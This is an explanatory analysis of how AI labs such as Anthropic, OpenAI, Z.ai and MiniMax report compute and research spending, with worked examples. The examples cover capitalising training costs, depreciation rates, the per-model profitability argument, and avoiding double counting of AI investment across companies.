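Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's research and inference compute for 2025 at $6.8bn in total. Based on Anthropic's filed figures, its compute expense was $4.381bn in the first nine months and about $3.0bn in the fourth quarter, or $7.3–7.4bn for the year. The estimate was therefore too low by $0.5–0.6bn, or about 8%.

Timing explains part of the difference, because the press reports behind the estimate described projections from December 2025, before the year had ended. The estimate and the filed expense probably also cover different costs. Epoch AI took a reported $4.1bn spent on "training" to be all of Anthropic's research compute. The estimate would leave out anything other than training and paid inference, such as computing for free users or general infrastructure, while the filed expense would include it.

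The estimate of total costs was much less accurate. Epoch AI added a projected loss of $5.2bn to revenue of $4.5bn and arrived at $9.7bn. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the operating loss was more than $8bn. With revenue of $4.585bn, costs must have exceeded $12.5bn. If computing cost about $7.4bn, staff and everything else cost over $5bn, compared with $2.9bn in Epoch AI's estimate.

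The $5.2bn was a loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), a measure that companies often adjust to omit share-based pay as well. Epoch AI meant its totals to include share-based pay, but the projection it relied on may have left it out. One-off costs could also have contributed, such as Anthropic's settlement of a class action whose members include the publisher HarperCollins. A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

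An 8% error is negligible when fitting a trend to compute spending that quadruples in a year, but the staff figure is less reliable.

### Commitments that are not yet expenses

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for something the company has not yet received, such as computing. It becomes an expense as the company uses the computing, which may be many years later. Anthropic's November amendment puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4bn, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total includes contracts it signed after September 30 and leases that have not started.

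Earlier reports gave much lower totals. In September, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, took $518bn from a draft of the prospectus. The October filing left the overall total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Tully counted $630bn in seven agreements, Kahn up to $750bn and Parekh about $800bn. Anthropic was also still signing contracts, and its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5bn to $121.3bn between the two versions, a week apart. Anyone quoting a total should give its date and say whether it includes leases.

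The payment schedule is more useful than the total. According to Sacra, $69.8bn falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, a cumulative total of about $447.5bn falls due before 2031, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's compute expense was about $21.8bn in the twelve months to September 2026, so the contracts already signed imply spending about 3.2 times as much in the following year. This is close to the tripling or quadrupling at the leading labs recently. The comparison is slightly loose, because a payment can fall due before or after the matching expense. The contracts average about $116bn a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, and about $30bn a year after that. The fall after 2030 probably only reflects when contracts expire.

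Labs can cancel some of their spending commitments. Tully calculates that Anthropic must pay about 70% of the $630bn, or $441bn, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month through May 2029 is much less binding. Three years at that rate would cost $45bn, but Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the sum Anthropic must pay is closer to $4bn. A forecaster might reasonably count the $45bn as planned spending, while a lender worried about bankruptcy would count only the $4bn.

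Customers can leave much more easily. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8bn of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than a fifth of its computing bill for the next twelve months. If demand disappointed, it would have more computing than its customers needed. It might use the surplus for research, so weak sales could increase research compute. A lab's commitments are therefore good evidence of how much computing it will have, but not of how it will use it.

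### OpenAI

OpenAI has published no comparable filing. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors lists revenue of $13.07bn, costs of $34bn, an operating loss of $20.92bn and a net loss of $60.4bn. The difference of about $39.5bn between the two losses appears to come from the same kind of revaluation of financing instruments as at Anthropic.

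Step one is already difficult, because these figures include no total for computing. The nearest substitute is what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier and one of its largest investors. These payments made up about 81% of cost of revenue and close to half of all costs, or nearly $17bn. The true compute figure could be lower, because Microsoft has also been entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue, so some of the money was probably not for computing. It could also be higher, because OpenAI rents from other suppliers too. The figures also can't be used to split computing between research and inference.

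OpenAI's treatment of training costs is also unclear. In its 2024 investor documents, it spread some research costs over several years. An audited statement leaves less freedom to do this, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 may not have been calculated the same way. If OpenAI spread research costs in one year's figures and expensed them in full in the next, reported spending would jump even if actual spending stayed the same.

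Operating figures still allow a rough comparison. In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent at least $2.70.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Epoch AI's figures for the two Chinese developers come from their listing documents. They include share-based pay but leave out financing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities.

Research took about 79% of MiniMax's computing budget in the first nine months of 2025 and about 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 60% for Anthropic in 2025. Z.ai's share may be high partly because it has earned much of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, where the customer pays for the inference. Labs with similar research efforts can therefore have different research shares because of their business models, so it helps to compare research spending in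 dollars as well.

MiniMax spent $2.70 on research compute for each dollar of revenue and Z.ai spent almost $6.80, so neither company could have funded its research from sales. Anthropic spent at most about 40 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

Hong Kong-listed companies mostly report under international standards or close equivalents, so the six tests for capitalising development would apply to both companies. Epoch AI's research compute figures are part of the companies' total expenses, so at least that much spending on training and experimentation has gone through the income statement. Any further training spending on the balance sheet would appear as additions to intangible assets under the heading "development costs".

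### Labs inside larger groups

AI spending is even harder to isolate for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI, because their parent companies report results for the whole group. Alphabet, which owns Google, has put the cost of developing its general AI models in a residual category that also contains corporate costs. Meta has included its AI research in the results of the division that runs Facebook and Instagram. The parent companies' accounts show total R&D expense and capital expenditure, but the R&D expense also covers engineers who work on search or advertising, and the chips bought with the capital expenditure serve many purposes besides training.

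Some of those chips serve rival labs. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic under the agreement worth $1.25bn a month. Counting everything SpaceX spends on these machines as xAI's training would therefore include computing that Anthropic uses. Google also develops its own models while being one of Anthropic's largest suppliers.

Suppliers' reports partly get around the problem and also help with private labs. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings with the US securities regulator that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds, but some contained computing contracts. For example, the data centre company TeraWulf disclosed a twenty-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky.

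The method misses the largest deals. Google and Amazon included theirs in company-wide totals, Broadcom guaranteed $29bn of debt for "a customer", and CoreWeave announced an agreement, reportedly worth $6.8bn, in a press release but did not mention it in its filings. A lab inside a group may have no outside supplier, because the group supplies itself. The group's total R&D expense and capital expenditure then set an upper limit on the lab's spending, but that limit is usually far too high to be useful. In that case, a table should leave the cell blank or give an explicit range.

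### Where readers go wrong

Adding up a lab's funding rounds can greatly overstate its AI investment, and for Anthropic the total would have been several times too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141bn by its October filing and still had $131bn. It had recorded about $16bn of compute expense alone since the beginning of 2025, but payments from customers covered much of its costs.

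Net losses are a poor way to compare even similar companies. In 2025, OpenAI's net loss of $60.4bn was less than 50% larger than Anthropic's, which was about $42bn, but its operating loss was roughly two and a half times Anthropic's. Dina reports that $34bn of Anthropic's net loss was an accounting charge.

Adding R&D expense to compute expense counts research compute twice. An easy check is to compare the sum with total costs. For Anthropic's first half of 2026, the two figures sum to $18.6bn, more than the company's total costs.

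Epoch AI's table lists nine months of spending for MiniMax and six months for Z.ai. In the unadjusted figures, Z.ai spent 29% more than MiniMax on research compute, but at an annual rate it spent almost twice as much.

Run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, causes a similar problem. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $80bn at the end of October, while its third-quarter revenue works out at $68bn a year. Dividing the October figure by annualised third-quarter computing costs would raise revenue per dollar of compute from $1.72 to $2.03, only because the revenue and costs come from different periods.

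Figures also change between versions. Before the amendment, Anthropic's third-quarter preview gave an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz, who cites Bloomberg. The filed figure was 15%. On revenue of $17bn, the difference is nearly $0.7bn, more than the quarter's operating loss.

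## Restating a lab's accounts with training as an asset

A reader who finds a lab's research spending among its expenses can use simple arithmetic to work out what the accounts would look like if the lab had capitalised it. Analysts have long done this for drug makers and technology companies. In *Research and Development Expenses*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran argues that profit should compare a year's revenue with the cost of earning that revenue, so money meant to bring in revenue over several years belongs with capital expenditure.

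The calculation requires the lab's training spending in each year and an assumption about how quickly the results of that spending lose value. Much of the disagreement about whether AI labs make money is about this rate of depreciation.

### The perpetual inventory method

Economists call the calculation the perpetual inventory method, because it keeps a running total much as a warehouse does. Each year's closing stock is whatever survives of last year's stock, plus new spending:

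K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + I(t)

Here K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, I(t) is the year's spending, and d is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock that loses its value each year. To restate profit, the analyst adds back the spending that the lab expensed and subtracts the depreciation instead:

Restated profit = reported profit + I(t) − d × K(t−1)

The imaginary lab spent $1bn, $3bn and $9bn on training. Suppose the stock loses half its value each year, so d is 0.5.

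| Year | Spending, $ billion | Depreciation, $ billion | Stock at year end, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.75 | 10.75 |

The lab reported a loss of $3bn in the third year. Adding back the $9bn it spent on training and subtracting a depreciation charge of $1.75bn gives a profit of $4.25bn. The result is still a profit if d is 1, meaning that everything the lab learned in one year is worthless by the end of the next. The third-year charge is then the whole $3bn spent in the second year, and the profit is $3bn. With d at 0.2, for an asset that loses value slowly, the profit is $5.24bn.

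The two terms that the analyst adds to reported profit always sum to the change in the stock. In the third year the stock grew by $7.25bn, from $3.5bn to $10.75bn, so a reported loss of $3bn becomes a restated profit of $4.25bn.

The formula starts depreciating spending the year after it happens, which suits a lab that finishes its new model on the last day of the year. It also needs a starting stock, and published figures rarely go back far enough to give one. This hardly matters for a fast-growing lab. Leaving out the first year's $1bn would understate the third year's depreciation by only $0.25bn.

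### How growth sets the size of the gap

Suppose spending grows at a steady rate g, where g is 2 if it triples every year. After a while the stock grows at the same rate, so this year's closing stock is (1 + g) times last year's. Putting that into the first formula gives

(1 + g) × K(t−1) = (1 − d) × K(t−1) + I(t)

and therefore K(t−1) = I(t) / (g + d). Depreciation is d times this. Expensing lowers profit by the difference between spending and depreciation, which is

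I(t) − d × I(t) / (g + d) = I(t) × g / (g + d)

So expensing lowers profit by a share g/(g + d) of the year's spending.

| Yearly growth in spending | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| Doubling | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Tripling | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| Quadrupling | 94% | 86% | 75% |

At a mature company that raises its research budget by 20% a year, the gap between the two versions of profit depends mostly on the depreciation rate. At a lab that triples its budget each year, the gap is two thirds of the spending even at the highest rate in the table. The leading labs have roughly tripled or quadrupled their compute spending each year, which puts them in the bottom rows.

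The gap between restated and reported profit closes when growth stops. If the imaginary lab keeps spending $9bn a year on training and earning $6bn after serving its customers, it loses $3bn every year when it expenses training. With d at 0.5, its restated result is a profit of $0.6bn in the fourth year, then losses of $1.2bn in the fifth and $2.1bn in the sixth, and it gradually approaches −$3bn. The third year's restated profit of $4.25bn was a fair description only if the models went on to bring in enough money, which they didn't. An investor who watched only restated profit would have seen the first loss two years later than one who watched reported profit.

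If the lab cuts its spending, the effect reverses. With $3bn of training spending in the fourth year, depreciation on the old stock would be $5.4bn, so expensing would make the lab look $2.4bn better off.

Ratios such as return on equity, which is profit divided by the owners' stake in the company, behave differently because capitalising raises both profit and equity. Lev, Sarath and Sougiannis (2004) worked out when the ratio rises in *R&D Reporting Biases and Their Consequences*. Ignoring tax, if the stock of capitalised spending grows at rate g, capitalising adds g times the opening stock to profit and (1 + g/2) times the opening stock to average equity. It therefore raises the return on equity only if the reported return is below g/(1 + g/2), whatever the depreciation rate.

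In 1991, the drug company Merck's research spending was growing by 15.7% a year, which puts the tipping point at about 15%. Its reported return on equity was 55%, above the tipping point, so expensing overstated its return. Capitalising the research reduces the return to 40%. For a lab that triples its spending, the tipping point is 100%. The result assumes positive earnings, so it does not apply to labs that are still losing money.

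### How long a model lasts

Every figure for d depends on an assumption about how long the results of training stay valuable. Evidence on released models suggests that this period is short, and it seems to be getting shorter.

One measure of a model's useful life is how long it holds the top position, which *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) puts at 41 days on average for frontier models. Another is how long the developer keeps it running. According to SoftwareSeni's *The Model Release Treadmill*, production lifespans are falling from 12–18 months towards six. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about 21 months after releasing it, and GPT-5.1 in March, after about four. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* reports that abilities found only in paid models tend to reach the cheap ones in closer to three months than a year.

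Labs also lose customers. Tunguz finds that after five months models keep between high single digits and about 40% of a group of new users, whereas software companies keep roughly 90%. If the model with the best retention continued to lose users at the same rate, it would keep about 11% of them after a year, which would make d about 0.9. That probably overstates the loss to the lab, because many people who leave one of its models move to its next one.

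A yearly formula can't handle an asset that lasts less than a year, but the same algebra works for any period. With four months as the unit, tripling every year means growth of about 44% per period. If everything the lab makes in one period is worthless by the end of the next, d is 1 per period. The share g/(g + d) is then 31%, compared with 67% for an asset that lasts one year, and the imaginary lab's third-year result would be a loss of about $0.2bn. The lab's loss is mainly a matter of accounting unless the asset's life is very short.

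But the money also bought knowledge that is still useful after the model is retired. Final training runs take a minority of research compute, and most of the rest goes on experiments. Researchers learn from these, for example, which data helps, which methods fail at scale and how to keep thousands of chips working on one job, and they use those lessons in the next model. The failed experiments are part of the cost of finding the successful ones. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much of this knowledge carries over from one generation to the next. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, probably helped it to develop GPT-5, and that some of the work on GPT-5 will probably help with later models.

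Depreciating the two kinds of spending at different rates shows how much this matters. Of the imaginary lab's $9bn, about $2.1bn went on things specific to the new model: the final run, the staff time on that run and the examples written for it. If that part lasts four months, the other $6.9bn loses a third of its value each year, and the proportions were similar in earlier years, the restated profit is about $3.6bn. The result therefore ranges from roughly break-even to a healthy profit, depending mainly on whether research carries over and much less on when any one model is replaced.

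Research should be valued by what it is worth to the lab, which can fall to zero while the knowledge is still good. Once every competitor has copied a training method, it remains useful to the world, but the lab that discovered it can no longer charge extra for it. This is a reason to choose a higher d for AI research than the slow pace at which scientific results go out of date would suggest.

### Each model as its own business

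Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the argument for looking past a lab's losses in August 2025, when he proposed treating each model as a separate company (Cheeky Pint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*). Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example. A lab spends $100m on a model that earns $200m the following year. That same year, the lab spends $1bn on a second model, which earns $2bn the year after, when the lab is spending $10bn on a third.

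| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from last year's model | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Training the next model | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Result if the lab expenses training | −100 | −800 | −8,000 |
| Revenue minus last year's training cost | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

The company's losses grow tenfold even though each model brings in twice what it cost to train. The last row applies the perpetual inventory method with d set to 1, so Amodei's accounts are a special case of the restatement above. It is a fairly strict case, because each model has only one year to earn back its cost.

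The example's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the cost of serving customers. Whether it describes real labs depends first on that cost. If serving customers takes more than half of the $200m in revenue, the remainder doesn't cover the $100m spent on training. Anthropic's gross margin was about 12% in the first half of 2025, shortly before the interview. At that margin, the first model would have returned only $24m. A year later the margin was about 85%, which would return $170m.

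The chip analyst Dylan Patel described a similar change in a 2026 interview. He said OpenAI had a negative gross margin when it served GPT-4 on an older generation of Nvidia chips. Computing now costs a lab roughly $10–15m per megawatt, he said, while Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50m per megawatt.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish revenue for individual models, so they counted all its revenue between the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on December 11. They estimated revenue over those four months at about $6bn and inference compute costs at about $4bn, leaving a gross profit of $2bn. Staff outside research ($1bn), sales and marketing ($0.5bn) and office and legal costs ($0.2bn) used up nearly all of that. Their median estimate of the operating margin before R&D was −5%, with a 90% range from −30% to 10%. This does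 not deduct the share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15bn on R&D in 2025. As development costs, they counted only the roughly $5bn spent between the release of its o3 model in April and that of GPT-5 in August. On these figures, GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it earned back two fifths of their development cost before OpenAI replaced the model. With GPT-5.2 included, combined gross profit was around $4bn by late February 2026, against more than $7bn of R&D, though they thought another three months of sales might close the gap.

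GPT-5 should not be charged the whole $5bn, because some of that research will serve later models, but it should be charged part of the cost of the research it inherited from before April. The perpetual inventory method accounts for both. Sevilla and colleagues assume that OpenAI's R&D was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, or about 32% every four months. If the stock of research lost half its value every four months, the charge against GPT-5 would be about $4bn, only $1bn less than the original $5bn.

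For the depreciation charge to fall to $2bn, which gross profit would just cover, the stock would have to lose no more than about 14% of its value every four months, or 36% a year. Whether research holds its value that well could be tested in principle, but not yet. The calculation is also generous, because it leaves out marketing and all staff outside research. After those costs, GPT-5 had nothing left to cover depreciation, so no depreciation rate could make it profitable.

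OpenAI spent more than $8bn on inference in 2025, of which only about $4.5bn was for paying customers. Treating the cost of serving free users as advertising would raise GPT-5's gross profit to nearer $4bn. Labs may well classify this cost differently, which is one reason not to compare OpenAI's 30% margin directly with Anthropic's 85%.

A simpler test doesn't require deciding which research belongs to which model. If a lab's gross profit exceeds its current R&D expense, and its R&D is growing, then gross profit also exceeds depreciation on past R&D, whatever the depreciation rate. Anthropic seems to have passed this test in the first half of 2026, with gross profit of about $13.9bn and R&D of about $9.7bn, though other operating costs led it to report a small loss. Amodei's claim was doubtful for 2025 but looks right for Anthropic in 2026.

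Critics have mostly questioned the assumption that the next model will also bring in twice what it cost. Amodei has compared models to drugs, which are expensive to develop and cheap to make. Foundamental's *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?* argues that the comparison fails without patents or switching costs, and that airlines, which keep buying better planes without getting much richer, are a closer match. Dubach considers a $10bn model that open-weight rivals, which anyone can download, match six months later. Its developer could then have less time than expected to earn the money back.

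Amodei concedes part of this. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a February 2026 interview, he thinks a lab that stopped training would be profitable for about two months and then obsolete. This doesn't fit well with the idea of treating each model as a separate company, because a real company that has paid off its factory can usually run it for a while. If a lab must continue training just to keep its current customers, that part of the training budget is a running cost, however long the resulting models keep working.

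The perpetual inventory method can account for value lost to competitors, but only if the analyst sets the depreciation rate, d, high enough. At the end of the third year, with d at 0.5, the imaginary lab would need to spend about $5.4bn over the next year to keep the value of its training asset constant. An optimist would count any spending above that as growth, while a pessimist would set d at 0.9, which raises the required spending to about $9bn.

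### Evidence from share prices and takeovers

Accounting researchers have argued for decades about whether such restated figures are useful to investors. In a classic 1996 study, Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis estimated how much a year's research raised US companies' operating income in later years. They used those estimates to set depreciation rates for each industry, then recalculated earnings and equity as if the companies had capitalised their research. The estimated useful lives were about five to nine years. The restated figures followed share prices and returns more closely than the reported ones. Lev and Sougiannis took this as evidence that capitalising research gives investors relevant information.

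This is good evidence that investors think research has value, but weaker evidence about accounting rules, since investors might be making the adjustment themselves. Lev, Sarath and Sougiannis looked into whether they do, using data on US companies from 1972 to 2003 and depreciating every company's research by 20% a year. They found that the market undervalued companies when expensing research understated their profits, overvalued companies when it overstated their profits, and corrected the mistake when the bias reversed. They also cite an experiment by Luft and Shields in which MBA students predicted profits less accurately when companies expensed spending on intangibles.

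Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis found that shares in companies that did research returned, on average, about as much as shares in companies that did none, as one would expect if investors adjusted for how the accounts treat research. The exceptions were companies with high research spending relative to a depressed share price, whose shares later earned unusually high returns. Researchers still dispute whether those returns reflected a pricing mistake or a reward for taking risk.

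US standard-setters had justified expensing research by saying that its benefits were too uncertain. *Capitalization versus Expensing* (Kothari, Laguerre and Leone, working paper 2000, journal article 2002) was the first paper to compare that uncertainty directly with the uncertainty of ordinary investment. It measured how much companies' earnings varied over five years, using more than 50,000 yearly observations from 1972 to 1992 as starting points. It then related that variation to spending on research and on physical assets, controlling for company size, debt, industry and growth. A dollar of research spending was associated with about three times as much variation in later earnings as a dollar of capital expenditure. The result held when companies with no research were excluded.

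Kothari and colleagues declined to draw a policy conclusion from their study, because standard-setters have to weigh how relevant a number is against how uncertain it is, and the study measures only uncertainty. An uncertain asset can still be valuable. They also report earlier work by Chambers, Jennings and Thompson, who found that investors valued a dollar of capitalised research about as highly as a dollar of plant and equipment.

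Later researchers have mostly assumed that intangible spending is investment and have tried to measure it better. In *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation* (2017), Ryan Peters and Lucian Taylor applied the perpetual inventory method to research and to 30% of selling, general and administrative costs, a rough stand-in for spending on brands, staff training and better organisation. Economists have long tried to predict investment from Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its capital. The ratio predicted investment better when Peters and Taylor included intangible capital in the replacement cost.

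Their rates were still assumptions taken from elsewhere. In *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, Ewens, Peters and Wang (2025) estimated such rates from acquisitions. When one company buys another, the buyer has to value the intangible assets that the target's own balance sheet left out. Ewens and colleagues looked for the depreciation rate and the share of administrative costs that best connected those values with the target's earlier spending. Because buyers tend to choose successful companies, they added failed ones to the sample. Their average depreciation rate for research was about a third a year, roughly double the 15% that many economists had been using.

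A depreciation rate of a third a year is close to the 36% at which GPT-5's gross profit would have covered its research costs. So if OpenAI's research keeps its value as well as research at an ordinary American company, GPT-5's gross profit roughly covered those costs. The retirement dates and user figures suggest that OpenAI's research loses value much faster. But those figures are for released models, and the takeover prices reflect everything a company knows, so neither is conclusive. Takeovers of AI labs would be a better source, though there have been few of them, and buyers often want the researchers as much as the research.

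### Whether labs should make the change themselves

Restating a lab's accounts on a spreadsheet is harmless, but whether labs should capitalise training in their published accounts is a separate question.

In *The End of Accounting* (2016), Lev and Feng Gu argue that companies should capitalise intangible investments with identifiable benefits and publish much more about what those investments are producing. Over about six decades, they argue, reported earnings and asset values came to explain much less of the difference in companies' market values, mainly because intangibles that accountants expense became more important. Aboody and Lev's *The Value-Relevance of Intangibles* (1998) provides some evidence that capitalising can work. It studied ten years of capitalising under the US rule for software that companies sell, and found that the amounts capitalised were associated with higher share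 returns and helped to predict later earnings.

A lender, however, cares about what it could recover if the borrower failed. Kothari and colleagues point out that research makes poor collateral because a half-finished project is hard to sell. A frontier model is an extreme case, since it might sell for very little after a year, when a newer model has overtaken it.

Defenders of capitalising answer that a lab runs hundreds of projects, and that a portfolio is much safer than any single one. Bierman and Dukes made this argument against the US rule in 1975. The standard-setters had already rejected it because they held that accountants must judge the benefits of individual projects, not of research as a whole. The argument also seems weaker for AI than for drugs, because a competitor's better model can reduce the value of everything a lab sells at once, whereas a drug that fails in trials doesn't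 affect the others.

If that happened, a lab that had capitalised its training would have to write the asset down. The imaginary lab could lose up to $10.75bn in one year, on top of its normal costs, after reporting profits throughout its growth. Expensing makes a growing lab's finances look poor, but it can't lead to a write-down like this because it records no training asset.

The case for capitalising is strongest for spending with the firmest evidence of future use, such as data licences that run for several years. A final training run has a useful life of four to twelve months, so little of its cost carries over into the next year unless the run finishes late in the year. The large sums go to experiments, which may also produce the lasting value, but their benefits are the hardest to trace.

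Expensing keeps I(t) visible in the accounts, a practical advantage for forecasters that neither camp makes much of. Anyone who disagrees with the implied life of zero can apply the formula with their own rate. If US labs start to record final runs as assets under the new software rule, forecasters will have to adjust R&D expense for those runs, as they must for chips a lab buys, before calculating a growth rate.

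## Adding up AI spending across companies

Reporters and analysts use "AI investment" for at least four different totals, which can be hundreds of billions of dollars apart.

| What the total adds up | Recent example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds | OpenAI's round of about $100bn | How much money can labs draw on? |
| Labs' expenses | Anthropic's $18.8bn of compute expense in nine months | How much computing did labs use? |
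| Capital expenditure | $720–740bn planned by four companies for 2026 | How fast are data centre owners adding capacity? |
| Commitments | More than $3tn at five companies | How much have companies already promised to pay in later years? |

A funding round measures money that investors provide or promise, and the lab may not spend it for years. The Information reported that OpenAI was finalising the first commitments for its $100bn round, but those commitments are a poor guide to what OpenAI spent that year. Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised when it filed to go public.

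The total of more than $3tn in commitments comes from 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese financial news site. The total covers leases, construction, energy and equipment at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The source is weak, but its figure of more than $1tn for Alphabet matches what the company told investors.

The same money can be counted in several of these totals. Suppose a cloud company invests $1bn in a lab, the lab spends it renting computers from that company, and the company spends the rent on chips. The funding, expense and capital expenditure totals each rise by $1bn, but the cloud company has bought only $1bn of chips. Microsoft and OpenAI have a relationship of this kind. In its annual report, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that it had put $11.9bn into OpenAI by June 2026 and recorded $24.1bn of revenue from it in the preceding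 twelve months.

### Following the imaginary lab's rent

The imaginary lab paid $6bn in its third year to rent computing for training, and expensed all of it as research. Suppose a cloud company bought $18bn of servers to supply the computing and expects them to last six years. It capitalises the servers and depreciates them by $3bn a year. Electricity, staff and buildings cost it another $1.5bn a year, which leaves $1.5bn of the rent for interest and profit.

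Adding the cloud company's capital expenditure to the lab's rent gives $24bn, but $4.5bn of that rent pays for servers whose full price is already in the total.

| $ billion | First year | All six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys servers | 18 | 18 |
| Lab pays rent | 6 | 36 |
| Simple sum | 24 | 54 |
| Part of the rent that pays for the servers | −4.5 | −27 |
| Sum without the overlap | 19.5 | 27 |

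If the rent stays the same, the simple sum is 23% too high in the first year and 100% too high over six years. The error is smaller when the industry is growing fast, because most of the servers are new and the labs have paid little rent on them yet. It would grow if purchases slowed.

There are two ways to avoid double counting. The easier one is to use either capital expenditure or lab expenses, depending on the question, and never add them. The other is to treat the two companies as one, as accountants do with a parent company and its subsidiary. The rent then cancels out because one part of the combined company pays it to another. The total is $22.5bn, made up of $18bn of servers, $1.5bn of running costs and the lab's own $3bn of spending on staff and data. Adding the lab's full $9bn of training spending to the $18bn would give $27bn.

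Outsiders rarely know how much of an AI lab's rent pays for servers, but they can find a range for combined spending. If an analyst adds OpenAI's costs to Microsoft's capital expenditure and subtracts nothing, some computing is counted twice. Subtracting the full $24.1bn that Microsoft charged OpenAI removes too much, because part of it paid for electricity and part was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than rent. The right total is between these two figures.

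The overlap between labs' and cloud companies' spending this year is often too small to matter. Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026 was less than 4% of the four biggest spenders' capital expenditure in the same period, so adding it would barely change the total even if all of it went to those four.

Companies' commitments overlap heavily. Anthropic has promised about $895bn, including $121.3bn to Google's cloud business. Google's parent, Alphabet, has promised $924bn in future purchases, plus $152bn in leases that have not begun and other obligations, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of those purchases are presumably for the machines that Anthropic will rent. Alphabet's commitments also include inventory, and it sells systems built on its own AI chips, so some of the equipment will probably end up as another company's capital expenditure.

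The $3tn total may also count some spending twice. Many of Meta's commitments are to rent computing from cloud companies. If the supplier is another of the five companies, the total may include both Meta's commitment to pay the rent and the supplier's commitment to buy the chips.

### Companies that train on their own chips

Suppose the imaginary lab had bought the $18bn of servers itself and used them only for research. Its research computing expense would be $4.5bn, of which $3bn is depreciation and $1.5bn is running costs. Renting identical machines would cost $6bn, because the rent also covers the supplier's interest and profit. A lab that owns its machines therefore appears to spend a quarter less on research computing than one that rents them.

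Adding the $18bn of capital expenditure to the $4.5bn of research expense gives $22.5bn, but this counts $3bn twice because the research expense includes depreciation. Subtracting the depreciation gives $19.5bn, the same total as in the rented case. To avoid double counting, an analyst therefore has to subtract most of the rent if the chips are rented, or the depreciation if they are owned.

That is hard to do for a real company. Microsoft's R&D expense of $35.6bn in the year to June 2026 included salaries, AI training costs and depreciation of the equipment its researchers used, but the company did not break the total down. A new FASB standard will require companies to show how much of each main expense category is depreciation and how much is employee pay. It will first apply to Microsoft's annual report for the year ending June 2028.

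Meta both owns chips and rents them. When it reported its 2025 results, Meta told investors that infrastructure, including cloud rent and depreciation, would drive most of the growth in its 2026 expenses. Adding Meta's expenses to the industry's capital expenditure would count both costs twice, because the industry figure already includes what Meta's suppliers spent on the equipment it rents and what Meta spent on its own.

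According to EisnerAmper's *US GAAP Considerations for AI Infrastructure* (2026), companies rarely add server depreciation to the recorded cost of software they sell, because they seldom use a server for only one project.

### How long an AI chip lasts

All these sums depend on how many years the servers last. The large cloud companies once commonly depreciated servers over three or four years, and most now use five or six. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the figures from their latest annual reports. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the commonest kind of AI chip.)

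| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None reported |
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Some cut from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to five and a half years | Most raised to five and a half in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None reported |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

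Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers on the same day that Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter life to faster technological change, particularly in AI, and report that it added $1.4bn to depreciation in 2025. Meta's change reduced its depreciation that year by $2.9bn.

Cutting a server's useful life from six years to three doubles its yearly depreciation. The imaginary cloud company's depreciation would rise from $3bn to $6bn, turning its $1.5bn a year for interest and profit into a loss of $1.5bn. The lab that rents the servers would pay the same at least until its contract came up for renewal, because the contract fixes the rent. A lab that owned them would see its research expense for computing rise from $4.5bn to $7.5bn for the same research.

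The effect is smaller across a whole company, because a shorter life also means that older servers are fully depreciated sooner. If spending on servers grew by 84% a year, as the total capital expenditure of the four largest buyers did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, total depreciation would be about 72% higher with a three-year life than with a six-year one. If spending were flat, total depreciation would be the same with either life.

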